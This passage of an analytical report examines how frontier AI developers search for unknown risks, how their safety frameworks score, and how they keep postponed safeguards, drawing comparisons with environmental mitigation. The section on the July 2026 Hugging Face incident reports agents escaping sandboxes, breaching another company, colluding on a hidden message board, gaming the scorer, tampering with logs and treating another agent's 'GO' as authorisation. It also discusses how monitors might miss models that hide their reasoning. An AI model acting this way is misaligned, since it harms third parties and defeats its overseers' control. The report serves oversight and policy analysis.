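where *n* is the number of events by then, which is random, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. If the size of the losses does not depend on how often events occur, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss.

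Suppose models like Heron cause four data leaks a year, each costing $2 million. An assessor who relied only on this history would expect losses of $8 million a year. A scenario writer then describes the pump failure, and the underwriters judge that it would happen about once in 50 years and cost $600 million. That adds $12 million a year, for a total of $20 million. The underwriters could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but leaving the scenario out means assuming its probability is zero.

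Having underwriters price scenarios could also discourage far-fetched ones. CEQ gave up worst-case analysis partly because critics could always add another misfortune. An underwriter can lower a scenario's probability with each misfortune added. Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

They are open about the main objection to their method. Probability normally applies to a list of possible outcomes, and for frontier AI nobody can write the list. When a bookmaker sets odds on a race, the chances of all the horses winning must add up to 100%. If an unknown number of other horses might join halfway round, a 30% chance for one of the known horses means little. Carpenter and colleagues accept that without a settled list of outcomes, reasoning about probability "loses much of its meaning". (They also note that some theorists of probability,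 such as Bruno de Finetti, did not accept the standard foundations on which this argument relies.)

An underwriter who completes the list with an entry for "anything else" can't estimate the expected loss from that entry, because it depends on cost as well as probability, and nobody can estimate the cost of an event that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues don't claim to eliminate this problem. If the estimates for the known scenarios are right, the total for Heron is a lower bound, because unimagined disasters can only add to it. The total might therefore show that the risk is above what society will tolerate, but not that it is below.

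The scenarios may be more useful than the total. Someone who describes the pump failure in detail will probably see that the utilities should schedule maintenance in different weeks, which is easy to arrange. The company can act on that without knowing whether the failure would happen once in 50 years or once in 500. But the evidence for the method is mainly a mathematical model, which can't show how often writers would think of the disasters that matter.

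### What companies have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined whether companies commit to any search of this kind. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. The study scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

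"Identification of unknown risks" makes up 20% of the score for identifying risks, and so 5% of the overall score. To do well, a company must commit to a dedicated search before release for new kinds of harm or new routes to a known harm, and explain why the searchers have enough time, access and expertise. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the unknown-risks score and one by outsiders for 30%.

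A separate criterion covers the search for novel risks after release. It counts for much less, but the scores make a useful comparison:

| Company | Overall score | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for novel risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
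| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding unknown risks before release. The other three got a little credit for brief remarks, Amazon and G42 for indicating that red teaming might reveal new risks and NVIDIA for saying it might test for "emerging risks". Even if a company adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion, it would score only 10% on unknown risks, compared with 54% overall.

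The standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues had modelled on practice in nuclear power and aviation, and Campos and Papadatos helped to write the study. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall. But the low scores on unknown risks depended little on fine judgements, because most of the frameworks contained no relevant commitment to assess.

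The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an AI Safety Index, assessed eight companies on the same question and was somewhat more generous. It found that Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no measures to identify new kinds of risk before release, but noted that the company does adversarial testing and pays outsiders who report flaws, either of which could reveal unknown threats. It described similar programmes at OpenAI. But those programmes look for "unknown vulnerabilities", which often means weak points in the company's own systems rather than new ways a model could harm people.

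Google DeepMind says it will keep assessing whether other kinds of severe risk may arise. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new assessments if they find any. The Future of Life Institute lists these workshops as a way of identifying unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues, however, gave Meta no credit for its search before release, but by far the highest score for its monitoring afterwards. The institute found no explicit process for identifying unknown risks at xAI, and no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek has since published a summary of its policy.

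Stelling and colleagues graded only the written frameworks, and the institute relied on public evidence, so neither set of findings shows what companies actually do. Anthropic described its open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the work might have been a one-off experiment. A company with a good red team and a short policy would therefore score badly. A grade can also be too high if a company doesn't follow its policy. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests.

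A written commitment still matters, because staff can cite it when a launch date approaches and somebody proposes to skip the search.

### OpenAI's rules in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI once committed to looking for unknown risks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) included "seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of five key elements. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, but OpenAI said this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to run a continual process for identifying, analysing and tracking categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet recognised.

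OpenAI's process was less ambitious than its promise. The company said it would keep reviewing whether to add a category, follow relevant research and watch for misuse of its models. These steps would mostly find risks that others had already identified or that had already caused harm. OpenAI did not commit to having a team search each new model for unfamiliar dangers before release, though someone at the company was responsible for asking what was missing from the list.

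Stelling and colleagues note that the current framework, from April 2025, no longer includes this commitment. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI places some other risks in research categories for further work, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to act independently for long periods.

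The measurability condition mainly affects risks that people have named but can't test for. Such a risk can't become a tracked category, so it has no threshold for the company to treat as crossed. The framework therefore requires less of OpenAI when the company is less able to measure a danger. Persuasion, for example, is no longer a tracked category. In 2023 OpenAI had four levels for it, and at the highest level a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Testing for that would have been very difficult, but the levels at least told outsiders what the company considered unacceptable.

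OpenAI could reasonably reply that a threshold nobody can measure is a weak safeguard, since staff would have no way to settle whether a model had reached it. Placing a risk in a research category also lets the company work on a test. But Meta does not require a risk to be measurable. According to the Future of Life Institute, it includes a risk if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. A developer could likewise track a severe risk without a test and limit the model's use until a test existed. Requiring measurability can also turn a lack of good research into a reason not to look for a risk. Cohere, for example, leaves out self-replication and nuclear risks on the grounds that studies of them are methodologically immature.

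An unknown risk would fail OpenAI's plausibility condition, which comes before measurability. To meet that condition, someone must identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and nobody can do that for a harm nobody has thought of. Dropping the measurability condition would therefore help with manipulation but would not have helped with Heron's pumps.

European rules go further than any of the twelve frameworks. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer's evaluations should include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". When developers compile their list of risks, the Code also requires them to consider sources of risk such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and its tools and access.

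The open-ended testing has the narrower stated purpose of improving the developer's understanding of "the systemic risk" under evaluation. A developer could read this as permission to look for surprises only within risks it has already listed. A regulator could also find it hard to show that a developer had done too little, because a careless search that finds nothing looks much like a thorough search that finds nothing.

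### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence about what a search for unknown risks can find. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents got out of their isolated environments and onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

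For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

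OpenAI had foreseen part of the incident. Its technical report on the incident (2026) says the company designed its network controls to prevent unauthorised outside connections and to keep a model's online actions visible. OpenAI had therefore identified the risk of an escape but underestimated it. It had also known for about a decade that AI systems cheat on tasks when cheating earns a reward. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

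OpenAI did not expect agents working on separate tasks to find one another. The agents left notes in a shared internal service, divided up the work, passed on what they had learned and took instructions from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part.

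Researchers had discussed collusion between AI systems before the incident. But OpenAI had set up its controls for agents that worked alone, and a group of agents that share their discoveries can do more than any one of them. The company therefore missed a route to a known harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, and called it "a major warning shot".

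A conventional red team would probably have missed the message board, because a tester who works with one agent at a time gives it no other agents to communicate with. A scenario writer might have done better by asking what would happen if many agents could write to the same service. The agents' own activity revealed the behaviour well before the attack. The first message appeared on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some agents reaching the internet without permission.

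On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity took down the shared service, and OpenAI's repair also wiped the board. The leaders of the response did not realise what the board was or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

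Somebody at OpenAI had discovered the unexpected behaviour more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the discovery did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the evaluations. The duty in environmental law to reopen a study has the same weakness, because it also depends on someone recognising that the new information is significant. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

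### Safeguards that did not depend on foresight

Several general safeguards would have helped even though nobody had predicted the message board. OpenAI already had most of them but did not use them in this evaluation because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restrictions.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, which checks a model's actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Separate software that checks a model's written reasoning already monitored much of OpenAI's training and internal coding work, but not these evaluations. In August, the company estimated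 that the current version of this monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had a reason to leave out some of these safeguards, since instructions to behave well might have lowered the scores it was trying to measure. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software can read a model's reasoning and alert a person without changing what the model does. OpenAI could therefore have measured the models' full abilities and still watched for trouble.

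Another general safeguard is letting an agent give up. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. The company is now training models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible. Rewarding a model only for success encourages it to try something else when it can't do the task, and OpenAI could recognize this without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

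OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today describes a system in which probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

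The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after studying the incident. It also used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour when it searched old records. The system may work well, but a stronger test would be an incident that OpenAI had not seen. The agents in the replayed incident also wrote very openly about what they were doing, even when they were trying to deceive the scorer. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

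The September incident, in which a model in training reached a public chatbot, is better evidence because it was a new event. A person began reviewing the monitoring system's alert within three minutes, although stopping the run took much longer. But the July incident also involved a model reaching the internet without permission, so the September incident shows that the system can catch a new case of a familiar problem. It doesn't show that the system can catch an unfamiliar one.

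This kind of monitoring checks whether a model departs from what its developers intended. It can catch misbehaviour nobody described in advance, as long as a reviewer would recognise it. Heron did not depart from its developers' intentions when it planned the pump maintenance, so its reasoning would have looked harmless to every layer of the system. To notice the danger, the company would have had to compare answers across customers or find out how the utilities used them, and it may not have had permission to do either.

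## Disagreement over whether postponed safeguards arrive

A developer that can't find every danger before release has to rely partly on safeguards it adds later. The California test described earlier helps judge whether a promise of later safeguards is specific enough, but it doesn't measure how often people keep such promises. Researchers have studied that follow-through for environmental projects by visiting sites after construction ended. AI companies have a much shorter record, and most of the evidence comes from comparing successive versions of their written policies.

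### What researchers found on the ground

Since 2012, national planning policy in England has required construction projects to show a net gain for wildlife. Local authorities therefore make planning permission conditional on features such as new trees and bat boxes. In the summer of 2024, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite, in *Lost nature*, checked 42 completed housing developments in five local authority areas for these features. They found 53% of the required features, or 34% excluding newly planted trees. According to the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife*, 75% of the bird and bat boxes were missing, as were 83% of the "hedgehog highways" (gaps that let hedgehogs move between gardens).

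Wild Justice, a wildlife campaign group, funded the study, and five areas may not represent the whole country. But a surveyor has little room for judgement about whether a bat box is there. Putting one up also requires no new science, so the builders' failures probably had more to do with effort and enforcement than with technical difficulty.

Builders in California kept more of their promises, but the results were often poor. A builder who destroys a wetland there may have to create or restore another. *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects Permitted Under Clean Water Act* (Ambrose, Callaway and Lee, 2007) examined 143 permit files from 1991 to 2002 and scored how fully the builders had met each condition. The average score was 84%, and builders had met every condition in 46% of the files. The permits required 445 acres of mitigation, and the builders delivered 417.

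The researchers also visited 204 sites and rated the wetlands against 47 reference wetlands around the state. Only 19% of the files had wetlands in optimal condition, and about a quarter had wetlands in marginal or poor condition. Compliance with the permit explained only about 13% of the variation in a wetland's condition, and meeting the acreage requirement explained less than 2%. Ambrose and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the permits, whose requirements mostly covered plants and largely left out the flow of water. Few permits contained performance standards. An AI developer could have the same problem if it promised to install a filter without specifying how many attacks it must stop.

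The true record may be worse, because the researchers found only 257 of the 429 files they looked for. They excluded 13 of the 257 over possible violations, such as a builder destroying a wetland and doing no mitigation.

Results elsewhere are no better. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, a global review, screened 15,715 articles and found only 32 reports of observed ecological outcomes. For about a third of the policies and individual projects, the reported gains made up for the losses. Most of the studies measured success by area, which the Californian results suggest is a poor guide to a habitat's condition.

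Replacement bat roosts in England are an example of a safeguard that officials assumed would work. A developer who wants to disturb a roost needs a licence and must provide a replacement. Natural England, which issues the licences, assumed that every replacement roost would succeed, according to the University of Bristol's *Lack of monitoring impairs bat conservation research*. *Mitigating the effect of development on bats in England with derogation licensing* (Stone, Jones and Harris, 2013) reviewed 389 licences from 2003 to 2005 and found that the overall effect on roosts was negative. Stone said that it was still impossible to assess how the developments and replacements had affected bat populations.

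### Whether anyone checked

A regulator can't enforce a promise if it doesn't know that somebody has broken it. *Wetlands Protection* (2005), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covered 152 permits under which builders themselves had to replace wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers had required monitoring reports in 89 cases, but only 21 of those files contained evidence that it had received one. Only 15% of the 152 files showed that the Corps had inspected the site. The Corps could fine a builder or revoke a permit, but it rarely did either. In some cases it had not written the requirements into the permit, so it had no legal recourse.

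GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026) describes an improvement since the 2005 audit. Most of the 85 files the auditors reviewed from three Corps districts contained at least one monitoring report, and inspections were more common than in 2005. The sample is too small to represent the country, and the auditors chose different districts from those in 2005, so better districts could account for some of the change. The auditors could not tell whether builders finished their mitigation on time, because the Corps doesn't collect the data.

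These were all promises to do something fairly definite, and a promise to devise a plan later may be even easier to neglect. The League of Women Voters (2021), a civic group, describes a Californian county that committed to developing a process for resolving water supply problems. The county's first progress report, in 2003, recorded "no progress", and no report in the next 17 years recorded any.

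### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, defined ASL-2 for the models it had and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Postponing this was reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew much about models that would need ASL-4, and the promise had a clear deadline.

The deadline for defining ASL-4 came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had missed it, because the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had changed the levels into sets of increasingly strict safeguards and removed the requirement to define future levels in advance.

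Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete reported this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", meaning tests that would show a model was getting close to those thresholds. The current policy did not describe these tests in detail. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

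Anthropic therefore kept part of the promise. It had thresholds to compare Opus 4 with when it ruled out the need for ASL-4. But the part it did not keep would have helped outsiders most, because they could have seen in advance which results would worry the company.

The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company to account. However, Anthropic designed this procedure, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

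### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a more important commitment, to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change was less sudden than it looks. Stelling and colleagues note that the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its own contribution to the risk was therefore small. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

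One of the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 was the ambiguity of the biology tests described earlier. Another argument for flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a score of 20 would force a company to stop work for a year, its staff have a strong motive to find that the score is 19. That motive is weaker if the company can respond in proportion to the risk.

The exception for a company without a lead reflects a third argument. If one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful companies. The argument is plausible, but almost any company in a close race could use it, and all of them could use it at once.

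The main drawback of the change is that Anthropic lost a reason to finish its safeguards on time. The old pledge was in force when Anthropic prepared ASL-3 early for Opus 4. Under the new policy, the company relies more on published risk reports, which can show outsiders that a safeguard is missing but don't stop the company from going ahead.

### Promises that became weaker or were never specific

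Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were able to compare two versions of a framework at two other companies. xAI revised its framework between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. Some of the changes were:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | Commits to it | Says only that xAI may show outside testers unredacted documents |
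| xAI: law enforcement | Will notify immediately | May notify |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | Will update them through red teaming and new threat models | May update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration over historical rates |
| Google DeepMind: competitors | No provision | May justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |

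Neither company clearly explained these changes, though there may have been good reasons for some of them. Google DeepMind may have found that "doubling the 2020–2024 rate" was impossible to measure, or it may have just wanted more flexibility. Readers can't tell which from the new version. Changes in wording also don't show what happens inside a company, which might do more testing than it promises.

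The study also found that companies often promise to develop safeguards without describing them. The version of Anthropic's framework before 3.0 committed the company to developing plans to audit its security programme, but did not describe the audits. Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". The gap between promised and described safeguards was widest for loss of control, where the median score for safeguards was 6% and most companies described research directions.

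Companies were more specific where they could borrow from an established field. Combining the best commitments from all twelve companies would have scored 74% for security against theft and 40% for safeguards on released models. Cybersecurity specialists have known for years how to protect a valuable file, so companies have little excuse for postponing their plans to prevent theft. They have a better excuse for postponing safeguards against loss of control, but outsiders then have no reason to count those safeguards as though they already existed.

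### What OpenAI added, and why

OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided for each piece of work whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

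OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework will cover safeguards during training as well as release.

Some of this came from a prior commitment, the Critical rules described earlier, which had been in OpenAI's policy since April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra one evening and announced it the next day, and the stricter rules took effect. The commitment, made more than a year earlier, worked as intended, although the company still had to build many of the safeguards.

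The incident prompted the other changes. OpenAI shut down the risky work in its research clusters before reaching any conclusion about Astra. No model had yet met the Critical threshold when the agents escaped in July, so the earlier promise did not require special safeguards for the prototype involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored that prototype because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

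His explanation shows a weakness in any promise that depends on a capability threshold. If the company underestimates the model, it won't know when to keep the promise.

The two-week pause is harder to attribute, because OpenAI gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Without the incident, OpenAI would probably still have tightened its rules for Astra in August, but it is much less clear that the company would have extended monitoring to Sol's evaluations.

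When a risk is unknown, a safeguard added after an incident may be the best possible outcome. But OpenAI had foreseen an escape and already had monitoring software, so it could have avoided part of the delay, and Hugging Face bore some of the consequences.

### When a late safeguard can still help

The value of postponing a safeguard depends on how likely it is to arrive and on what the company can do if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous. Using the earlier table, the expected cost is $56 million for release with safeguards, $200 million for release without them, and $100 million for waiting a year. If the makers release Heron now and promise the safeguards for later, and *q* is the chance that the safeguards arrive and work, the expected cost is

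56*q* + 200(1 − *q*)

This is less than the cost of waiting only if *q* is above about 69%. The real threshold is higher, because the formula leaves out any harm done before the safeguards arrive. If Heron's makers were only as reliable as the English housebuilders, at 53%, they should wait.

If Heron runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it if the safeguards don't arrive. Suppose it does so after three months, and that both the harm and the cost of keeping Heron off the market build up evenly over a year. A failure then costs $50 million in expected harm and $75 million for the nine months without Heron, or $125 million in total. Releasing now is better than waiting if *q* is above about 36%, which is roughly half the threshold without the option to withdraw.

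It helps only if the makers would really use it, and only against harm slow enough to interrupt.

If the developer publishes the weights, it loses that option, and monitoring and request filters on its own servers don't affect copies on other people's computers. For those safeguards, *q* is close to zero however sincere the promise is, and the expected cost is close to $200 million. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to finish these safeguards first or show that the model is safe without them.

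Judging by the wetland records, checking seems to work better when the regulator does it before granting something the builder wants. Many American builders now buy credits from mitigation banks, mostly private companies that earn the credits by restoring wetlands. The Corps' Omaha district inspects a bank mainly when the bank asks for more credits to sell. In 2016 the Jacksonville district suspended one bank's sales after finding too many exotic plants at its site. The bank drew up a plan and began work, and within five months the site had improved enough for the district to lift the suspension.

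An AI developer could accept a similar arrangement, in which it can't add customers until an outside evaluator confirms that the promised safeguard works. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied fall far short of this. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo goes further. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether it had followed its procedures, as the Californian builders mostly had, and not the results.

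The consequences of failing to deliver postponed safeguards are also mild. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company earning billions could treat that as a minor expense, and it can avoid the fine by promising less. OpenAI (2026) says in the introduction of its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and those practices are the easiest to drop.

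Competition makes all of this harder, because an AI company that delays a model to finish a safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't. A builder who pays for a new wetland at least knows that the same law applies to other builders. For this reason, some frameworks compare a company's risk with that of its rivals. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. It is probably right, but if every company measures itself against the others, one company's weaker safeguards give the rest a reason to weaken theirs. A rule that bound all of them would address both problems.

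### Telling learning from retreat

Defenders of flexible policies say a company should revise a promise when it learns the promise was a bad one. OpenAI calls its policy a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Obsolete, a critic, agrees that new information can justify a change. Wetland officials face the same issue. GAO found several files in which the performance standards in the original plan had changed or disappeared in later monitoring reports. Officials explained that a standard sometimes turns out to be unrealistic, for instance because of a drought, but a builder who had neglected the site would want the standard changed just as much.

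A company's reason for a change is easier to judge if the company states it at the time and marks what it removed. Anthropic did this much better with version 3.0 than with its promise about ASL-4. But a good explanation isn't enough to show that the change was justified, because a company backing away from its commitments can also write one.

Timing is better evidence of whether a developer is retreating or learning. If Heron's makers raised their biology threshold from 20 percentage points to 30 in the same month that the model scored 25, the change would look like retreat. It would look more like learning if they had made it a year earlier, after an outside study found that novices with 25 points of help still failed at a later stage of making a pathogen. In October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4, so this was not a last-minute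 change to get a finished model out.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is learning should sometimes discover that its rules were too lax. OpenAI did in August 2026, but only because of an attack on another company. Every change in the table above made a commitment weaker or vaguer, but the table includes only changes that lowered a company's score, so it can't show whether xAI and Google DeepMind became stricter elsewhere.

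A company could also say in advance what would change its mind. Heron's makers might write that they will relax the threshold only if two outside studies find it too strict, and will tighten it if users get around the safeguards more than five times in a year. Outsiders could then compare each revision with the evidence the company had said it would need.

The most informative evidence about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy will be what the company does when one of its risk reports describes an inadequate safeguard. If it restricts or delays the model although the policy no longer requires it to, its claim that it needed flexibility to make better decisions will be easier to believe. If it releases the model on schedule and postpones the safeguard again, the critics will have the better case.
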